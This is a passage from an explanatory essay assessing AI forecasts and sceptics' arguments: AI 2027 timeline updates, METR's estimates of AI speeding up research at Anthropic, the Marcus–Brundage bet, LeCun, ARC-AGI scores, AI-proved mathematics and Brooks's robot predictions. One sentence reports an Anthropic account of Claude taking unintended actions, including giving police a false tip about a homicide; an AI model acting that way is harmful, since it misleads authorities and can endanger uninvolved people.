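The 65% is an average across categories as different as share valuations and coding tests. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The scenario was also faster than its forecasters' medians, so they should have expected actual progress to fall somewhat behind it.

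In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against AI 2027, because a graph in the scenario showed four hours by the end of the year. But the graph didn't come from the model, as the physicist had already complained and Lifland had agreed. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model.

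By August 2026 the forecasters trusted time horizons less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which time horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite one would do. They preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In their simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time was five months:

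log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. His final median was earlier because he also weighed other methods.

Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about than a time horizon is, but it is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in a survey, but people tend to overestimate such gains. Starting from 1.2 moves Kokotajlo's date to the spring of 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027. That range is wide, but much narrower than the one the time horizon requirement produced.

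### The November 2026 forecast

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the results METR published on 5 November after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, during which METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's central estimate, from a combined index of benchmark scores, was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

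Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what 80% of the extra speed comes to:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

It put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, although actual progress had been behind the scenario since 2025. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

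All the forecasters now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as general AI, so this part of the update is a forecast of general AI arriving very early.

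Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had written it quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. They called their attempt to explain why their previous model had been so wrong "highly preliminary". One of their supporting methods extrapolated from people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which they thought might be too optimistic.

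The evidence from Anthropic also has weaknesses. METR said that it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the central estimate to 1.4. The 80% share was a guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

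A small experiment gives some independent support. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with a single, well-defined task, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

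### What the gap list contributed

In 19 months Lifland's forecast date moved about three years later and then more than four years earlier. The main reasons he and his colleagues gave were changes in their assumptions about how research effort turns into progress, how fast time horizons double, and how much AI speeds up research. None of the main reasons was that AI had crossed one of the seven gaps sooner or later than expected, partly because nobody could tell whether it had crossed one. Lifland and Jurkovic had defined a milestone for each gap, but they noted that no existing benchmark could test these milestones. The list therefore couldn't show which part of the forecast had gone wrong, which is the most useful thing such a list can do.

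The speed-up assumption mattered more than the gaps. In Lifland's April 2025 version, if overall progress had reached 1.7 times the 2024 pace, AI would be a little over a third of the way through the list of gaps. Because progress keeps accelerating, the rest would take only about ten more months, so the superhuman coder would arrive in the autumn of 2027. With the new speed-up assumption, the old gap list thus gives nearly the same date as the new methods.

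The list of gaps gives a different date if the forecaster starts from time horizons instead. Suppose the best AI now has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% one, and the same ratio today would put the 80% horizon at about 7 hours. A month-long project takes 160 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would cross the first gap in early 2028, and six more gaps would remain. The two dates can both be right only if AI can greatly speed up research before it can reliably do month-long projects.

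Some evidence favours the slower answer, and it concerns the gap that worried FutureSearch most. METR's November tests included work that no program can score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

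Designing a useful evaluation also requires knowing what is worth finding out, a skill Lifland and Jurkovic left out of the definition of a superhuman coder. They guessed that the first superhuman coder would choose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading company, but their list of gaps doesn't include learning to do so. An AI would have to learn this to become a superhuman AI researcher.

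## Arguments that one missing ability puts general AI far off

The decompositional argument can also be used in reverse, to argue that general AI is far off because it needs an ability that looks intractable. For example, an AI that writes excellent code but can't tell which experiments are worth running is not general AI. Someone who thinks machines won't learn to choose experiments well for a long time can therefore conclude that general AI is distant, however fast their other abilities improve.

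The reverse argument has a logical advantage. If general AI requires X, it can't be more likely than X by a given date, however the parts depend on one another. The argument requires neither a complete list of parts nor the assumption that anyone can combine them.

The argument that general AI is far off because machines lack some ability X assumes that general AI requires X, that machines lack X today, and that X will be slow to arrive. It also relies on the proxy premise, that the tests machines fail measure X. Dreyfus was right in 1965 that general AI would need natural language, but wrong that digital computers could never handle it.

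### Reasoning and reliability

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In March 2022 Marcus argued in his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that neural networks would not become trustworthy reasoners unless researchers combined them with systems that manipulate symbols.

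Marcus has also offered bets on his views, which makes him easier to score than most critics. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet about what AI would be able to do by 2029, but Musk didn't take it. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus again offered to bet against him, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and was right. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, grades Musk's as "mostly false".

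The most useful bet is one that somebody accepted. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including when to laugh;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
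- write biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

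Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he loses. At those stakes, Brundage should be at least 91% confident (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both have promised to donate whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

The list is harder than it looks. Suppose that the judges turn down the books and the screenplays. AI then has to do all of the other eight, and if each has an independent 90% chance, the chance of all eight is

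0.9^8 ≈ 43%

In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. AI has since made great progress on several of the bet's tasks, especially discoveries, games and checkable proofs, and the bet has another year left.

Marcus's prediction that neural networks would hit a wall was wrong, since they now solve problems in mathematics and programming that defeat most experts. His complaint about reliability has held up better. In an October 2026 report linked by AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic described unintended actions by its AI, Claude, such as giving the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Marcus mistakenly thought that unreliable systems couldn't progress much further. They can make substantial progress wherever their work is easy to check, as when a computer can verify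 a proof.

### Physical common sense and planning

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an unusually clear example in a podcast in January 2022. If you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too. LeCun said that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly the next year, which counts against his claim. It had picked up the fact from text, as language models did with Lenat's whistling kettle, even though people seldom write such facts down.

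In talks in 2023 LeCun added a mathematical argument. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

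The formula multiplies many probabilities and assumes that mistakes can't be undone, so it has the same weakness as the ten-step forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Models that reason at length often correct their earlier mistakes. They still write one token at a time, yet they now complete programming tasks that take people a week.

LeCun also said that language models can't plan because they have no internal model of how the world works. The best evidence against this comes from simple games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that faced unfamiliar games without instructions, wrote down their mechanics as logical rules, and planned its moves in its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But these are turn-based games on a small grid, and a kitchen is much messier. LeCun often points out that any ten-year-old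 can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher without practice. No robot on sale can do that in a stranger's house, so this part of his case still stands.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

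In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He blamed OpenAI for making laboratories secretive and for drawing everyone into work on language models. Scores on his test seemed to support him, since GPT-3 had scored 0% and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, about 5%. But in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 87.5%.

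| Version | Released | What it tests | Early scores | When AI passed 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Finding a hidden rule in grids | 0% (GPT-3) | December 2024 (87.5%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with harder rules | Under 5% | By December 2026 (91.25%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learning a game without instructions | 0.51% | September 2026 (99.9%), but only if the model keeps its reasoning between moves |
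| ARC-AGI-4 | Planned for early 2027 | Inventing new ideas | – | – |

The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. By December 2025, the best commercial models scored about 54%, according to figures collected by IntuitionLabs. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware.

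The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. In July 2026 the best verified score was only 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had already solved a famous problem in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of the low score to the test's software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. This raised scores on the public games to about 99%, although they also replayed games with low scores using a second model or setting and kept the better result.

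In December, GPT-6.2 Astra still scored higher when it could carry its reasoning forward (100%) than when it could keep only the notes it chose to write (70.3%). The best score under the notes-only setup, which is the standard one, is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. In July, a critic could have taken a score of 7.78% as proof that language models can't learn on the spot, when much of the failure came from not letting them carry their reasoning forward. Critics often warn that a model may pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, but a model may also fail the test despite having that ability.

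Chollet was right that bigger models alone would not solve his puzzles, but wrong to treat language models as a detour, since the best scores on all three versions come from systems built around them. After the 2025 competition, ARC Prize still had "New ideas still needed" on its website. There were some new ideas in 2026, but no single breakthrough. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87% on the second version and 76% on the third, and attributes its results to many complementary choices in design and training.

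Marcus could also claim some credit here, because systems that write down rules and run them as programs combine neural networks with symbols, as he recommended. But the networks write the symbols themselves, which is not what most advocates of symbolic AI had in mind.

### Recombination and original mathematics

A common claim is that language models only recombine what people have already written. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues compared them to parrots. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, because nobody has written down the answers.

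On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, and most of the rest are general proofs. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them.

A count like this can mislead, because some problems stay open only for lack of effort. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a website tracking Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because somebody had found an old solution. To avoid this, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the past six months, more than from 1992 to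 2025. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

These results involve recombination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", and also remarked that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse again and again. If applying a known technique where nobody had thought to use it is mere recombination, then much of the best human mathematics is too.

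People have also learned from AI systems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and The Decoder reports that within a week mathematicians had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in them could do many new things.

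The strong version of the claim, that models can't produce new knowledge, is therefore false. A weaker version, that they can't ask a fruitful new question or build a theory that nobody requested, is still open. The October results don't settle it, because people chose the 4,000 problems.

### Robots and driverless cars

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about robots, AI, driverless cars and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. The predictions are mostly about how slowly technology reaches the real world, and only some concern an ability that general AI would need.

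| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory shows a conversational program that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | 2023 | About right |
| A laboratory shows a robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 | Held |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Holding |
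| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Holding |
| Driverless taxis pick people up and drop them off anywhere they like in part of a major American city | 2032 | Wrong (2024) |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Holding |

Brooks's prediction about taxis is the clearest miss. Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, eight years earlier than Brooks thought possible. Brooks has stressed that Waymo's staff still advise cars that get stuck. That is a limitation, but nobody sits at the wheel, and his prediction was about where passengers could get in and out.

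Brooks's predictions about hands and homes look good, and they fit the late arrival of robots that fold laundry. But only an early success can refute a prediction of the form "no earlier than 2030". Somebody who wrote "no earlier than 2200" beside every entry would have the same record on robot hands so far, and would be less likely to be proved wrong later. Brooks will be right whether dexterous hands go on sale in 2031 or 2070, but the later they arrive, the less informative his prediction will have been.

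Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet, partly so that it wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Marcus's earlier offer to Musk had included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Leaving out such tasks helps Brundage, because sceptics have their best record on physical work.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a newer argument of this kind, in which the missing ability is learning on the job. He had tried using language models for routine work such as editing transcripts, and found that they did it fairly well but did not "get better over time the way a human would". An employee, he wrote, becomes valuable by learning the firm's preferences and learning from small mistakes. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work.

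An AI that did a job much better in its sixth month than in its first, without its developers retraining it, would count against the claim that this ability is far off. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this ability. Frieder's system keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse, and nobody trains the model on the test games. Systems like this learn from experience, but over hours and from games that give quick, clear feedback, whereas a new employee learns over months from colleagues who may never explain what they want. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories under the ten-domain definition of AGI, and it is not yet clear whether good notes are an adequate substitute.

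Patel's date is also a sign of how much the reverse argument has changed, from LeCun's "never" to a delay of about seven years. Patel added that progress could be very fast after that delay, because copies of one model could pool what they learned in every job.

### When a passed test was a poor proxy

When AI passes a test that critics had set, the critics often reply that the test was a bad one, and sometimes they are right. Deep Blue won at chess and could do nothing else. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first test. That score is not evidence of general intelligence, because the program can't hold a conversation or do arithmetic.

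In both cases the critic can point to something the system fails at that the test was supposed to stand for. The reply is fair when the critic has evidence of this kind, or evidence that the system used a shortcut, such as answers in its training data. Defenders of AI can also fairly blame a failed test on how it was run, if they then change the setup and show that the score goes up, as OpenAI did.

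The claim that models don't really reason becomes untestable if its defenders answer every success by saying that the problem didn't need reasoning, and their only evidence is that a model solved it. Marcus often says that companies patch well-known failures and that new ones are easy to find. Anyone could test this by having a neutral person write new questions every year and counting the models' errors. Without such a count, the claim can't be proved wrong, because with enough people using AI, somebody will always find a foolish answer.

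The best way to keep people from dismissing a test as a poor proxy after AI passes it is to have them say beforehand what a pass would mean. Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of their ten tasks "would be strong evidence" of generality, so if Marcus loses, he can't fairly say that the tasks were poor proxies.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and uses each new test to measure the gap that remains. In 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. New versions of the test are therefore part of the plan, and an AI passing one of them doesn't refute Chollet. How long each version lasts is still informative. The first lasted 61 months, the second at most 20, and the third a little over five if models are allowed to keep their reasoning.

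The low score at each launch is less informative because the designers look for tasks that current AI fails. A score near zero on ARC-AGI-4 next spring would show that they had found some, but a score still near zero in 2030 would be good evidence that something important was missing.
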